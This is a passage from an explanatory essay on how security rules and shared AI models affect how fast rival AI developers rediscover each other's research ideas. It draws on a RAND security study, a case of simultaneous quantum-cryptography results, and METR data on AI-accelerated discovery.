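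The RAND researchers then described five levels of protection. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of secrets and checks for disloyal insiders. The top two require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Developers might need government help and years of preparation to reach them. From the second level up, the main method is to divide up information so that few employees know a whole secret.

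These restrictions would probably slow a developer's own research, because its staff would hear fewer of their colleagues' ideas. In the example with 20 ideas, suppose strict security cut a developer's discovery rate by a quarter. It would then hold about eight ideas instead of ten. The developer could still gain overall if rivals had been getting most of their ideas through its leaks, but it would be worse off if they had been finding them on their own.

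The RAND study deliberately excludes the chance of independent discovery, so it can't settle which is more likely. It does note that a stolen secret is most valuable to a thief who already has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Leaks therefore help a well-funded rival more than a small one, and a well-funded rival is also the most likely to find the idea independently.

### When AI does the research

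Researchers who use the same AI model may make the same discoveries more often. In August 2026, two teams submitted papers three hours apart that solved the same open problem in quantum cryptography, according to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted one, and Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, two professors in California, submitted the other. Both teams used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra but took different approaches.

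The people involved worked independently, but they had the same powerful assistant, which may have supplied important steps to both. The case is therefore closer to two results from a common source than to completely independent discovery. It is also a single case that made the news because of the three-hour gap, so it can't establish how often this happens. But Ananth said that when someone mentions an open problem, the first thing to do is see whether GPT can solve it. If many researchers do this, then when one finds a result within the model's reach, others will usually find it soon after.

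In the model of rediscovery, a tool that makes every developer five times as fast cuts the average gap between five developers from 6 months to about 5 weeks. If only one sealed developer had the tool, its lead would grow. It would hold about 19 of the 20 ideas, as many as five ordinary developers who pooled theirs, while each rival held ten.

Public data don't yet show AI speeding up the kind of research that improves AI. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 note from METR, which evaluates AI models, found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient. Even so, AI had contributed to records in two of them, contests to train a small language model or an image classifier as quickly as possible. One AI system cut the image-training record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent.

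Computer security provides a contrast. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. METR's note gives several possible reasons for the difference, including that people have spent much more on AI searches for vulnerabilities and that AI companies may be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. However, AI companies have announced many efficiency gains from using their own AI tools. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI said that a training process which GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored had made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient.

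Companies have also begun to withhold this kind of help from their customers. Anthropic said it had made the public Fable 5 model less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips. A rival that rents Fable 5 would get less help with AI research than Anthropic could get from an unrestricted version. Two cryptography teams reached the same result in one day with the help of a shared model, but a shared model restricted in this way would do less to keep AI developers level. Rivals with equally good private models could cancel the advantage, but outsiders can't see how those models compare.
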